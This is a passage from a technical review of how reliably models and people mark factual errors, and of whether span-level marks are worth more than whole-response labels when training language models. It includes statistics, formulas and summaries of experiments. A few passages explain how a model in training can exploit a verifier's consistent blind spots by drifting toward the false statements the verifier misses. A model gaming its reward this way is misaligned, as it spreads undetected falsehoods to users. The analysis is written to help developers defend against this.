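Kasner and colleagues compared six models with human annotators on three tasks. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned before answering.

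| Task | Texts | Human annotators | Best F1, same category required | Best F1, any category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in texts written from data | 1,200 | Crowdworkers | 0.33 (o3-mini) | 0.46 (Gemini 2.0) |
| Translation errors | 2,854 | Professional translators | 0.26 (Claude 3.7) | 0.37 (Claude 3.7) |
| Propaganda techniques in news | 100 | Experts | 0.14 (Gemini 2.0) | 0.34 (Gemini 2.0) |

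F1 here gives partial credit for marks that partly overlap. The stricter version counts an overlap only if both annotators chose the same category, such as "contradictory" or "misleading".

The first task, on texts about weather, phones and football, is the closest to checking facts. A second crowdworker annotated 475 of these texts. By most measures, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 agreed with a crowdworker at least as well as the two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

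That is a low standard, although only 50 of 230 applicants had passed the qualification test. When seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 texts, their average F1 with one another was 0.44 with categories required, compared with 0.33 for the best model against the crowdworkers. On propaganda, the best model scored 0.20 on gamma, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on spans, well below the 0.31 between experts.

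Some models also marked errors in almost every text. Crowdworkers left 29% of the data-based texts unmarked and o3-mini left 36%, but GPT-4o left only 5%. The professional translators left 66% of the translations unmarked, while GPT-4o left 7%. A developer who converted GPT-4o's marks into response-level labels would get "contains an error" for nearly every text.

### Checking the human marks too

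Kasner and colleagues reviewed 216 model marks without knowing which model had made each one, and judged 49.5% of them correct. Only about half of the text in those correct marks overlapped with human marks. They therefore reviewed 108 crowdworker marks in the same way and judged 45.3% correct.

Half of the 216 model marks came from the propaganda task, which the human sample did not cover. The data-based texts allow a fairer comparison:

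| Verdict on the mark | Models | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partially correct | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong category | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 108 | 108 |

If feedback only records where an error is, a mark with the wrong category is still usable. Including such marks, 79 of the 108 model marks (73%) and 70 of the 108 human marks (65%) were at least partly right. The three reasoning models did best, with 33 of their 54 marks fully correct, compared with 19 of 54 for the other three models.

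The sample is small, only one reviewer judged each mark, and the researchers drew equal numbers of model marks from each category, so rare categories count for more than they would in practice. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat crowdworkers' marks as the standard. If 65% of their marks point to real problems and they find 65% of all real problems, a perfect checker would score an F1 of only 0.65 against them. Two independent annotators of that quality would score about 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 against each other, close to what the best models achieved. So a reader can't tell from a low score whether the model or the crowdworker was wrong.

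Older datasets with one label per text have similar problems. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four models label samples from four datasets for factual consistency, and two experts reviewed every case where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels. GPT-4's accuracy was 73% against the original labels and 83% against the corrected ones. The correction somewhat favours the models, because the experts did not review cases where the models agreed with the original label and both could have been wrong.

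### Newer models

Kasner and colleagues' models date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest study to theirs with newer models, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao's *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), is again on translation. It counted two marks as a match if they shared at least one character. F1 was 0.51 between people and 0.39 to 0.44 between models and people. The gap was wider for minor errors, where F1 was 0.33 between people and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people. The four models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, were not the strongest available, and two ran with reasoning switched off.

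The models were also bad at counting characters. In at least 80% of cases, the start and end positions they gave did not match the words they quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues searched for the quoted words instead. A developer who wants token-level penalties from a model should ask it to quote the error rather than give its position.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The model and two human annotators saw the same evidence and judged whether each claim could be traced to it. Kappa on this question was 0.96 between the two people and 0.64 between the model and the human labels.

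The model approved 95% of the 158 claims that people considered traceable. Its precision was about 0.89, which implies that it also approved roughly a third of the other 53. Training should discourage untraceable claims, so overall accuracy would make the labels look better than they are.

### How much depends on the evidence

GPT-4o did well at marking errors in PsiloQA, where it had both the relevant passage and a correct answer. Rykov and colleagues report an IoU of 0.71 between its marks and those of three people on 100 English answers, compared with 0.77 between the people. However, the two figures use different references, because people were compared in pairs, while GPT-4o was compared with everything that at least one of the three had marked. On Mu-SHROOM, using such a union as the reference instead of the majority's marks lowered people's own IoU by 0.10, so GPT-4o may have agreed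 with the people as well as they agreed with each other. It scored higher than they did on average precision, which rewards giving higher scores to the characters that people marked, at 0.84 against 0.80.

Rykov and colleagues also trained a small detector on GPT-4o's marks and tested it on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, which people had marked. The detector's IoU was about 0.58, close to the average of 0.56 for human annotators when each was compared with the majority of the others.

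PsiloQA has no condition without evidence, but *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared three conditions using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the same prompt. The model judged 63 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC and 55 climate claims from ClimateCheck.

| Evidence | Accuracy, AVeriTeC | Accuracy, ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |
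| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Found by a simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |

On AVeriTeC, the model lost four correct answers out of 63 when it had no evidence and 31 when it had poor evidence. It may have already known many of the claims, so the loss without evidence might be larger for obscure facts. The loss from poor evidence is the more useful finding, because a verifier in training usually has to work with whatever its search returns. A team in the Mu-SHROOM competition also concluded in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) that effective retrieval was essential for marking hallucinated spans.

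Checkers can also be less accurate when the evidence is complete but long. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a model judging whole answers scored an F1 of 0.71 when the source was under 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it was over 5,000. The F1 of a smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

### Different claims from the same response

Two claim-level checkers can disagree even before they verify any claims, because they may extract different ones. Rajendhran and colleagues measured this by comparing their single-call checker, VeriFastScore, with VeriScore, the slower checker used to train it. They used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether two claims meant the same thing, since exact wording matched far less often.

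| What happened to VeriScore's claims | Evidence retrieved by claim | Evidence retrieved by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim, same verdict | 71.6% | 66% |
| Same claim, different verdict | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Claim missing | 12.3% | 15% |

The columns come from different test sets, so the difference between them is not due to the evidence alone. Where both checkers extracted a claim, they gave different verdicts on 18% of claims in the first column and 21% in the second.

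In one example, a response includes the claim that navigating a rainforest is hard because unpredictable weather can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriFastScore extracted the claim that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and labelled it supported. VeriScore extracted "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and labelled it unsupported. Both labels are reasonable for the claims as extracted, but a developer who applied VeriScore's label to the original sentence would penalise a true statement.

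Checkers can also omit claims, which hides any errors in them. Rajendhran and colleagues checked VeriFastScore's output on 21 responses by hand and found missing claims in about 29% of them. In half of those cases, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so a false statement near the beginning would not have been penalized.

Belikova and Rykov point out that the number of claims also affects the score, as it did with the Curie biography, because it sets the denominator. Suppose one checker splits the true part of a response into 9 claims and another splits it into 19. If the whole response gets a single reward, one false date lowers that reward by 0.10 under the first checker and by 0.05 under the second. A penalty placed directly on the date doesn't depend on how a checker divides the rest of the text.

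Mapping claims back to the original words can also change which words are marked. Rykov and colleagues adapted FActScore to mark words that appeared mainly in unsupported claims. On the English part of PsiloQA, these marks had an IoU of only 0.26 with the spans GPT-4o marked directly, even though the adapted FActScore also used GPT-4o.

### Why rankings can be right when verdicts are wrong

Despite these disagreements, VeriFastScore's scores correlated strongly with VeriScore's, at 0.80 for individual responses (with evidence retrieved by sentence) and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 language models. Mistakes on single claims have much less influence on an average over many claims.

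Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and wrongly accepts 30% of false ones. If a share $t$ of a model's claims are true, the share that the checker accepts is on average

$$0.9t + 0.3(1-t) = 0.3 + 0.6t$$

A model with 90% true claims scores 0.84 and one with 80% scores 0.78. Both scores are too low, but their order is correct, and with 2,000 claims per model, chance will hardly ever reverse it. The order is reliable as long as the checker's error rates are similar for both models.

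The same checker is much less useful for single claims. Out of 100 claims by the better model, it rejects 9 of the 90 true ones and 7 of the 10 false ones, so 56% of its rejections are wrong. For the weaker model, 36% are wrong, so the checker's rejections become less reliable as the model improves.

Comparisons between two responses fall in between. If two responses each made 20 claims, with two false in one and four false in the other, this checker would score the better response higher about 63% of the time, score the worse one higher about 21% of the time and give both the same score otherwise. A preference pair built from those scores would often favor the worse response, so training needs many pairs for such mistakes to average out.

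Audits of real checkers suggest that these error rates are plausible. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If training penalised every claim labelled "unsupported", about a third of the penalties would fall on supported claims. The true share could be higher, since the claims on which both people agreed were probably easier to judge.

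Rajendhran and colleagues found the opposite pattern in VeriFastScore. They judged 8.5% of its verdicts on 401 claims to be wrong, and 76% of those errors were unsupported claims marked as supported. One researcher did the review with the labels visible, which may have made them seem more accurate than they were. The audit of VeriScore is stronger evidence about errors on single claims, but it covers a different checker, so both patterns may be real.

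*SpanUQ* (2026) estimates how uncertain a model is about each span. Its automatic pipeline labelled 291 of 2,000 spans incorrect, and human annotators, who had to cite an outside source for every judgement, confirmed 77.7% of those 291 labels.

*LLMpedia* (2026) shows how errors can cancel in the totals. A model judge labelled 33 claims supported, 33 refuted and 33 lacking sufficient evidence, while a human expert's counts were 37, 24 and 38 respectively. The supported totals differ by only four, but the expert agreed with at most 24 of the judge's 33 refutations. Many of the disputes were about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or simply didn't mention it.

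### Errors that repeat

Having several people label the same item reduces random mistakes, as the majority votes described earlier show. But a verifier's mistakes often have a fixed cause, such as a misleading web page, a gap in its knowledge or a faulty method of splitting sentences, so running it again tends to produce the same mistake.

Suppose a verifier is wrong on 20% of claims in a single run. It gets 10% of claims wrong every time, and errs at random on each of the others with a probability of about 11%. Taking the majority of three runs lowers the error rate to about 13%, but adding more runs can't lower it below 10%.

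Changing the prompt adds less variety to the answers than changing the model. Nahum and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task with four prompts, and its answers agreed with a kappa of 0.71. Between four different models, kappa was 0.52. Part of that difference comes from two small, weak models, but larger combinations of models and prompts matched the corrected labels better. Untrained crowdworkers had a kappa of only 0.07, so averaging their labels could remove a lot of noise but would require many votes.

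Using different models as judges doesn't guarantee reliable labels. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two model judges and two biotechnology students assessed medical claims with the same rubric. Agreement among all four was low, and one model hardly agreed with either student on the verdicts. Developers therefore need some human labels to find out which judge to trust.

A checker can also look better than it is when the labels used to test it contain the same mistakes it makes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a model judge against several sets of labels for the same answers. Its F1 was 0.69 on human-verified labels but 0.93 on labels made by a model with nearly the same prompt, although those labels were only about 75% accurate. Random errors had the opposite effect, and F1 fell to 0.61 when the researchers flipped a random 15% of the verified labels. VeriFastScore's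 agreement with VeriScore could be inflated in the same way, because any mistakes it learned from VeriScore count as correct.

A verifier's repeated error does more harm in training because the model can learn to exploit it. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of most kinds of false statement but only 20% of wrong award dates, which make up a tenth of all false statements when training starts. It still catches 83% overall. If training gives +1 for an approved statement and −1 for a rejected one, a wrong award date receives +0.6 on average, while any other false statement receives −0.8.

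If training then removes nine tenths of the other errors but none of the wrong award dates, 100 errors become 19, including 10 wrong dates. The verifier catches only 53% of these remaining errors. If it had instead missed 17% of all errors at random, every kind of false statement would have earned an average reward of −0.66, and the model would have had no reward for shifting from one kind to another.

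Existing experiments give little evidence of how large this effect is. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an error detector on labels with either consistent or random mistakes and found no significant difference in F1, which was 0.63 to 0.64 with both kinds and 0.66 with clean labels. But the detector learned from a fixed set of answers, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning keeps writing new ones and can drift towards errors the verifier misses.

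People also make consistent mistakes, such as overlooking errors in confident text, and a model can exploit those in the same way. A verifier is easier to exploit because a single system may label every response in a training run, while a group of annotators makes more varied mistakes.

One protection is to combine checkers that work differently. *Beyond fabrication* paired Claude Opus 5.5 with a rule-based program that looks for the source of each number. On claims set aside for testing, 91 of the 102 that the model approved were traceable, compared with 51 of the 52 that both approved. Requiring both to approve misses many traceable claims, because the program alone certifies only about half of them. A developer could reward the claims that both approve and leave the disputed ones out of training.

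## What statistics says about a fixed budget: more detail or more responses

With a fixed budget, a developer can pay for error spans to be marked in a few responses or for a single label on each of many responses. Marking spans is better value if it provides more information for the same money. A rough break-even calculation requires measures of how strongly errors within a response are correlated and how reliable the labels are.

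### Ten sentences from one response

Ten sentence labels from one response are not ten independent observations. A model that knows little about a person tends to get several facts about them wrong, so after two false sentences a third is no great surprise. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of AI systems. If any two of $n$ labels from the same response have correlation $r$, together they are worth

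$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent labels. Ten labels are therefore worth 10/(1 + 9r), which is 2.7 at r = 0.3 and 1.2 at r = 0.8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this kind of correction as a sliding scale. At one end a perfectly correlated group counts as a single observation, and at the other every label counts in full.

Anyone with sentence labels can calculate r. If a share $p$ of all sentences is false, and $c$ is the chance that a sentence is false when another sentence in the same response is, then r = (c − p)/(1 − p). With 10% of sentences false overall, c is 37% when r = 0.3 and 82% when r = 0.8. At r = 0.8, answers are almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. Many responses in *HalluTruthQA-4K* have a localized error in an otherwise plausible answer, which suggests a low r, but Min and colleagues found that errors cluster in biographies of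 obscure people, which suggests a higher one. Published measurements of r for factual errors are hard to find, so it is best to try several values.

The labels from one response carry at most as much information as 1/r independent labels, however long the response is, where r is the correlation between labels within a response. At r = 0.3, the limit is 3.3 independent labels. Labelling 40 sentences gives the equivalent of 3.1, only slightly more than the 2.7 from labelling ten.

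### What a noisy label is worth

If annotators label correct sentences +1 and false ones −1, but give the wrong label with probability $\eta$, a correct sentence gets an average label of $(1-\eta)-\eta = 1-2\eta$ instead of 1. The contrast between correct and false sentences shrinks by that factor, while the random scatter stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a contrast grows with the inverse square of its size, so a noisy label is worth $(1-2\eta)^2$ of a clean one. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) derives a required sample size with the same factor.

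Nobody observes η directly, but agreement reveals it. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong. If they are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, raw agreement is

$$A = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2A - 1 = 1 - 4\eta + 4\eta^2 = (1-2\eta)^2$$

A label is therefore worth about 2A − 1 clean labels, where A is the rate at which annotators agree. At 92% agreement, each annotator is wrong about 4% of the time and a label is worth 0.84 clean labels, while at 50% agreement it is worth nothing.

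The rule also assumes that annotators err equally often in both directions and that the two labels are about equally common. Kappa equals 2A − 1 when chance agreement is 0.5. When factual errors are rare, kappa is the better measure of how useful a label is. In the earlier example, where 10% of sentences had errors, 92% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.56.

### The break-even price

Multiplying the two factors gives the value of a marked response:

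$$V = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r} \times (2A - 1)$$

The table shows V for ten sentences. If a clean response-level label counts as one observation, V is also the break-even ratio between the cost of marking errors in a response and the cost of labelling the whole response. At r = 0.3 and 92% agreement, marking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.3 times as much as the response-level label.

| Correlation r | A = 100% | A = 92% | A = 80% |
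|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Response-level labels are also noisy, so the developer should divide V by their value. Preferences with 74% agreement, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' highlighting project, are worth 0.48 each. Compared with those preferences, the 2.3 rises to 4.7.

The form of the annotation task matters at least as much as the statistics, because the measured time ratios lie on both sides of the break-even point. If marking spans adds 9% to the annotation time, then at 92% agreement it is the better use of the budget for any r below about 0.75, even compared with error-free response-level labels. If it takes four times as long per response, it is the better use only for r below 0.12.

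Multiplying the two factors can slightly undervalue the marks. If an annotator's mistakes on different sentences are independent, some of them cancel out and the figure rises from 2.3 to 2.6. If the annotator misreads the source and gets all ten labels wrong together, no mistakes cancel out and 2.3 is correct.

A bigger correction concerns the verdict "contains an error", which is often worth less than one observation. Suppose each of ten sentences is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, so that a share $f = (1-p)^{10}$ of responses is flawless. For learning which kinds of sentence are false, a clean verdict is worth

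$$\frac{10\,p\,f}{(1-p)(1-f)}$$

clean sentence labels. (This is ten times the squared correlation between the verdict and the label of one sentence.)

| False sentences | Responses with an error | Value of a verdict | Break-even price of ten clean sentence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.91 | 11 times the verdict |
| 10% | 65% | 0.59 | 17 times |
| 32% | 98% | 0.10 | 98 times |

At the highest error rate, a verdict is nearly worthless because almost every response gets the same one. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, describe the extreme case, where every group contains both a positive and a negative item. All groups then get the same label, and the two kinds of item cannot be told apart from any number of group labels. Learning to predict the verdict itself is much easier, since the number of labelled groups needed grows only logarithmically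 with group size. A reward model can therefore predict verdicts well without having learned which sentences are false.

### Marking fewer sentences in each response

Since each further sentence from the same response adds less, marking only part of each response can pay, even though the annotator has to read the evidence every time. If reading costs $c_R$ per response and judging costs $c_S$ per sentence, the most information per dollar comes from marking

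$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_S} \cdot \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

sentences. With the earlier example's 6 minutes of reading and 30 seconds per sentence, that is about five sentences at r = 0.3 and ten at r = 0.1. The gain over marking everything is modest. At r = 0.3, five sentences out of ten provide about 9% more information per minute than all ten.

Ning, He and colleagues (2019), in *Partial Or Complete, That Is The Question*, found a similarly modest gain from labelling many items partly instead of a few items fully. They made the comparison by discarding labels from finished datasets, keeping the total number of labels the same. The gain appeared in all three language tasks they tested, such as putting events in order of time, where one label restricts the others. According to their theory, the advantage disappears when labels are independent. They counted every label as equally expensive and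 left out the time an annotator needs to understand the whole item.

### Where the calculation falls short

The calculation treats sentence labels and response-level labels as interchangeable, but they teach a model different things, even when both are accurate. A labelled pair of responses also carries information about helpfulness and completeness, which sentence checks ignore. A developer who needs that information can't replace all the pairs with sentence labels, however cheap those labels are.

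More responses can also mean more prompts, which add subjects that the existing data lacks. The formula doesn't account for this, although new topics help more than new questions on old topics in the training experiments described later. Extra responses to the same prompt add less because they tend to share errors. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that repeated attempts from the same starting point are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The same limit applies to sentences within a response.

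However, 10/(1 + 9r) probably understates how useful marks are for training. It measures how well the labels estimate an average error rate, while training depends on learning which features are associated with errors. Some features, such as an exact date, vary from sentence to sentence within a response. For these, the usual correction in regression multiplies r by the feature's own correlation within responses. If both are 0.3, ten labels are equivalent to 5.5 independent labels instead of 2.7.

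A verifier's repeated errors are not noise of this kind. If it makes the same mistakes in every run, it agrees with itself perfectly, so 2A − 1 would give its labels full value. The agreement figure therefore has to come from annotators or models that make different mistakes.

### What learning theory says about step-level labels

Theorists have studied a related question in reinforcement learning. A learner sees sequences of $H$ steps, such as the sentences of a response, and receives either a score for every step or one score for the whole sequence. It must then find a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing each next step.

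Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that whole-sequence scores are enough, at a limited extra cost. Their method looks for a scoring rule for single steps whose sums match the observed totals, and uses that rule to fill in the missing step scores. With $N$ scored sequences, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ satisfies, up to a constant,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

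with probability at least 1 − δ. Here $J$ is the true average total score, $\hat{J}$ is the estimate and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate scoring rules. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation and how often the data contain that step. For a fixed C, the number of sequences needed grows as a power of their length and not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that any larger advantage of step-level labels in practice probably comes from weak algorithms.

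The theorem assumes that the score of a sequence is the sum of its step scores, that the true scoring rule is among the candidates, and that C is not too large.

A factor that is a power of the length can still be large. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives more exact bounds for sequences of $H$ steps. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the worst case, a learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ sequences with one score each, or at least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ sequences with a score for every step. Step scores therefore reduce the number of sequences by at most a factor of about $H$, which is ten for a response of ten sentences. Even then, the learner needs about as many labels, because each sequence has ten instead of one. This matches the top left entry of the break-even table, where marking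 a response span by span is worthwhile at up to ten times the price of labelling it as a whole.

The type of whole-response label matters more than these powers suggest. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each sequence into $m$ equal segments and gave each segment one label. Using more segments helped a great deal when the label was a thumbs up or down, but hardly helped when it was the sum of the step scores plus noise. A long segment with a high total almost always gets a thumbs up, so that label gives little information about any single step.

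Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended this to much larger problems. With yes/no labels, they prove that the learner's total shortfall over its training grows at least in proportion to

$$e^{H r_{\max}/2m}\,\sqrt{m}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible score for a step. With ten steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, this is 148 for one label, 17 for two, 6.1 for five and 5.2 for ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first split, so labelling each paragraph might achieve nearly as much as labelling each sentence. If $r_{\max}$ is only 0.2, a single label already gives 2.7 and the advantage of splitting disappears.

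### Whether the assumptions hold for factual errors

Factual errors fit the first assumption well if the annotator reports a number. Each sentence can be wrong by itself, so the number of false sentences in a response is exactly a sum over its sentences. An annotator who has checked a whole response can write "two errors" as easily as "contains an error", and the theory is a good reason to ask for the count.

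The verdict "no errors" is a product of sentence labels (1 for true, 0 for false), so one false sentence changes it. Ren and Xie prove that when the goal and the labels are both of this kind, the number of sequences a learner needs can grow exponentially with their length. In their worst case, the learner needs at least 256 sequences of ten steps, or 268 million of 30 steps, to be sure of getting reasonably close to the best policy. Flawless sequences are extremely rare in that case. If 2% of sentences are false and errors are independent, 82% of ten-sentence responses are flawless, and the verdict is far more informative.

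Emadi's main argument for step-level labels applies less well to facts. In a chain of reasoning or a production line, each stage blurs the effect of earlier ones, so the final result contains exponentially less information about the early steps. But a false date in the first sentence of a biography counts against the response as much as one in the last sentence, unless the model bases further false statements on it.

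*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a compatible result for models that learn to check reasoning. Training on final outcomes can also teach a model to check steps, but this works less well when the outcome depends less on whether the steps are correct. A factual verdict on a response depends entirely on whether its claims are correct, while a preference also depends on style and completeness.

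The second assumption is harder to meet. A reward model can learn from totals that exact dates about obscure people are risky, but it can't learn that 1913 is wrong for Curie's Chemistry prize from a single response containing that date, unless it has other evidence or prior knowledge. Even short sequences can be difficult if the scoring rule is complicated. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features when the learner receives only totals. When it receives step scores, the number of attempts grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

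Coverage is the weakest point of the guarantee when it is applied to language models. The "situation" in which a model writes its next token is all the text so far, which hardly ever occurs twice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when DPO works on tokens, covering each step amounts to covering whole responses, so C can grow exponentially with length. Their guarantee is then weak and can't rule out a large advantage for marks.

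## Training experiments in which people supplied the feedback

In theory, marking errors could have a large advantage over labelling whole responses or almost none, so only experiments can settle the question. Few projects have trained one model on errors that people marked and another on people's judgements of whole responses. The best-known comparison, by Wu and colleagues in 2023, is still the closest to a fair test on factual errors, because the same workers gave both kinds of feedback and spent about the same time on each.

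### Marks and preferences from the same workers

The researchers started with T5-large, a small model by today's standards, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers. For each of 2,835 other questions, workers then marked errors in one of the model's answers and separately compared four answers. The comparisons yielded 14,981 pairs after the researchers dropped the roughly 12% that were ties. Each kind of feedback took about 284 hours in total and cost about $4,700.

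Preferences trained one reward model with a single score per answer. Marks trained separate reward models for relevance and factual errors, and a third model scored completeness. During reinforcement learning, each token $y_t$ of an answer received

$$r_t = 0.3\,R_{\text{rel}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{fact}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{comp}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

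where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that token. $R_{\text{rel}}$ is +1 or −1 at the end of a sub-sentence, $R_{\text{fact}}$ is +1 or −1 at the end of a sentence, and $R_{\text{comp}}$ is a score at the end of the answer. All three are zero elsewhere. If the reward models make no mistakes and every sentence in the Curie biography is relevant, each true sentence earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the one with the false date earns −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, before the completeness score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

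The learning algorithm spreads credit from each reward back over earlier tokens, giving less weight to tokens further back. The best settings the researchers found multiply the weight by 0.95 per token for marks and 0.99 for preferences. If nothing else discounts the reward, the weight falls to about 0.36 after 20 tokens with marks and takes about 100 tokens to fall that far with preferences. Credit for a sentence therefore stays mostly in or near that sentence.

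| Automatic score | Before feedback | Preferences | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with no predicted factual error | 0.749 | 0.781 | 0.816 |
| Share of sub-sentences with no predicted relevance error | 0.513 | 0.482 | 0.513 |
| Completeness score | −0.053 | 0.101 | 0.139 |

Training on marks gave better factual scores, but those scores come from the same reward model that guided the training. It classified only 77.8% of sentences correctly, so some of the improvement could come from learning to write errors that the reward model misses. Human evaluation is better evidence. The workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions and found fewer factual errors after training on marks than after training on preferences. Both kinds of training reduced factual errors compared with the starting model.

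The advantage in overall quality is much less certain. Workers preferred the model trained on marks in 61 comparisons (30.5%) and the other model in 49 (24.5%), and called the remaining 45% a tie. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time. The researchers would have needed about 1,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

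The factual score also depends heavily on how the three rewards are weighted. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became shorter and the factual score fell to 0.760, below the 0.781 from training on preferences. When they lowered the weight to 0.2, the factual score rose to 0.860, apparently because the model drew more material from the passages. Researchers can adjust these weights when they train on marks, but not when they train on a single preference score. The gap of 0.035 between marks and preferences therefore partly reflects the weights they chose.

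The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of location either. The researchers trained the completeness model on pairs of answers, which they ranked by how closely each answer's information matched the worker's corrected rewrite. Training on marks thus also benefited from the rewrites and from a separate score for each kind of problem.

### Why the preference reward model learned so little

The preference reward model correctly predicted which answer a worker preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues say accuracy was low because judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for one kind of problem. They contrast this with the completeness model, which was right on 70.9% of its pairs. However, a fixed rule produced the labels for those pairs, which probably made them easier to predict than people's choices.

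Disagreement between workers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they agreed on 74% of pairs, the rate implied by the kappa in the 2025 highlighting project, each worker would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a perfect reward model would still match 85% of the labels. Two other causes are plausible. All four answers to a question came from the same model, so the differences may have been slight. The 14,981 pairs also overlapped, since they came from rankings of only 2,835 sets of answers.

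Even this weak reward raised the factual score from 0.749 to 0.781, because its errors partly average out over the 80,000 answers generated during training. A larger reward model might learn more from the same preferences, which would narrow the gap between training on preferences and training on marked errors.

### Marks turned into rewrites

In their 2025 highlighting project, CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own passage-by-passage revisions of 277 marked answers, without using a reward model. Human judges and an automatic judge compared the resulting models on new prompts, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings.

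| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from the best model (95% interval) | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the fully revised answers | 0 | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Plain preferences (A/B pairs) | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
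| Stepwise edits, random subset | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | Best model | 1629 |

The model trained on all stepwise edits led the one trained on plain preferences by 169 points, which means it should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81% of comparisons. It is wide because the human judges made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, about 12 for each pairing of the seven models. The automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons and put the lead at 207 to 291 points, but it may reward qualities in the rewrites that people care about less.

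Unlike the other preference-trained models, the one trained on plain preferences had not first learned to imitate the fully revised answers. Imitation alone did not raise the rating (1377, against 1383 for the original model), so the missing step probably doesn't explain much of the gap, though it could still have prepared the other models to learn more from the edits. The loss functions also differed, because standard DPO worked better in validation tests for plain preferences, while a variant designed for very similar pairs worked better for all the edits. Training on stepwise edits with standard DPO could fail completely.

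Each comparison with 277 pairs uses the same number of pairs for both methods, but probably not the same amount of human time. At the project's recorded times, 277 plain choices take about 32 hours. If the researchers used both answers from each item, 277 marked answers take about 17.5 hours, so marks gave better results with little more than half the human time.

The results are weak evidence about factual errors. "Factually wrong" was one of 19 reasons for disliking a passage, along with others such as wordiness and lack of depth. The judges also chose the better answer overall, and nobody counted false statements.

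### Separating location, rewriting and the number of pairs

The larger number of pairs can't account for most of the lead over plain preferences. Training on 277 stepwise edits already gave a 155-point lead, and using all 1,303 added 14 points. The interval around that 14-point difference is too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

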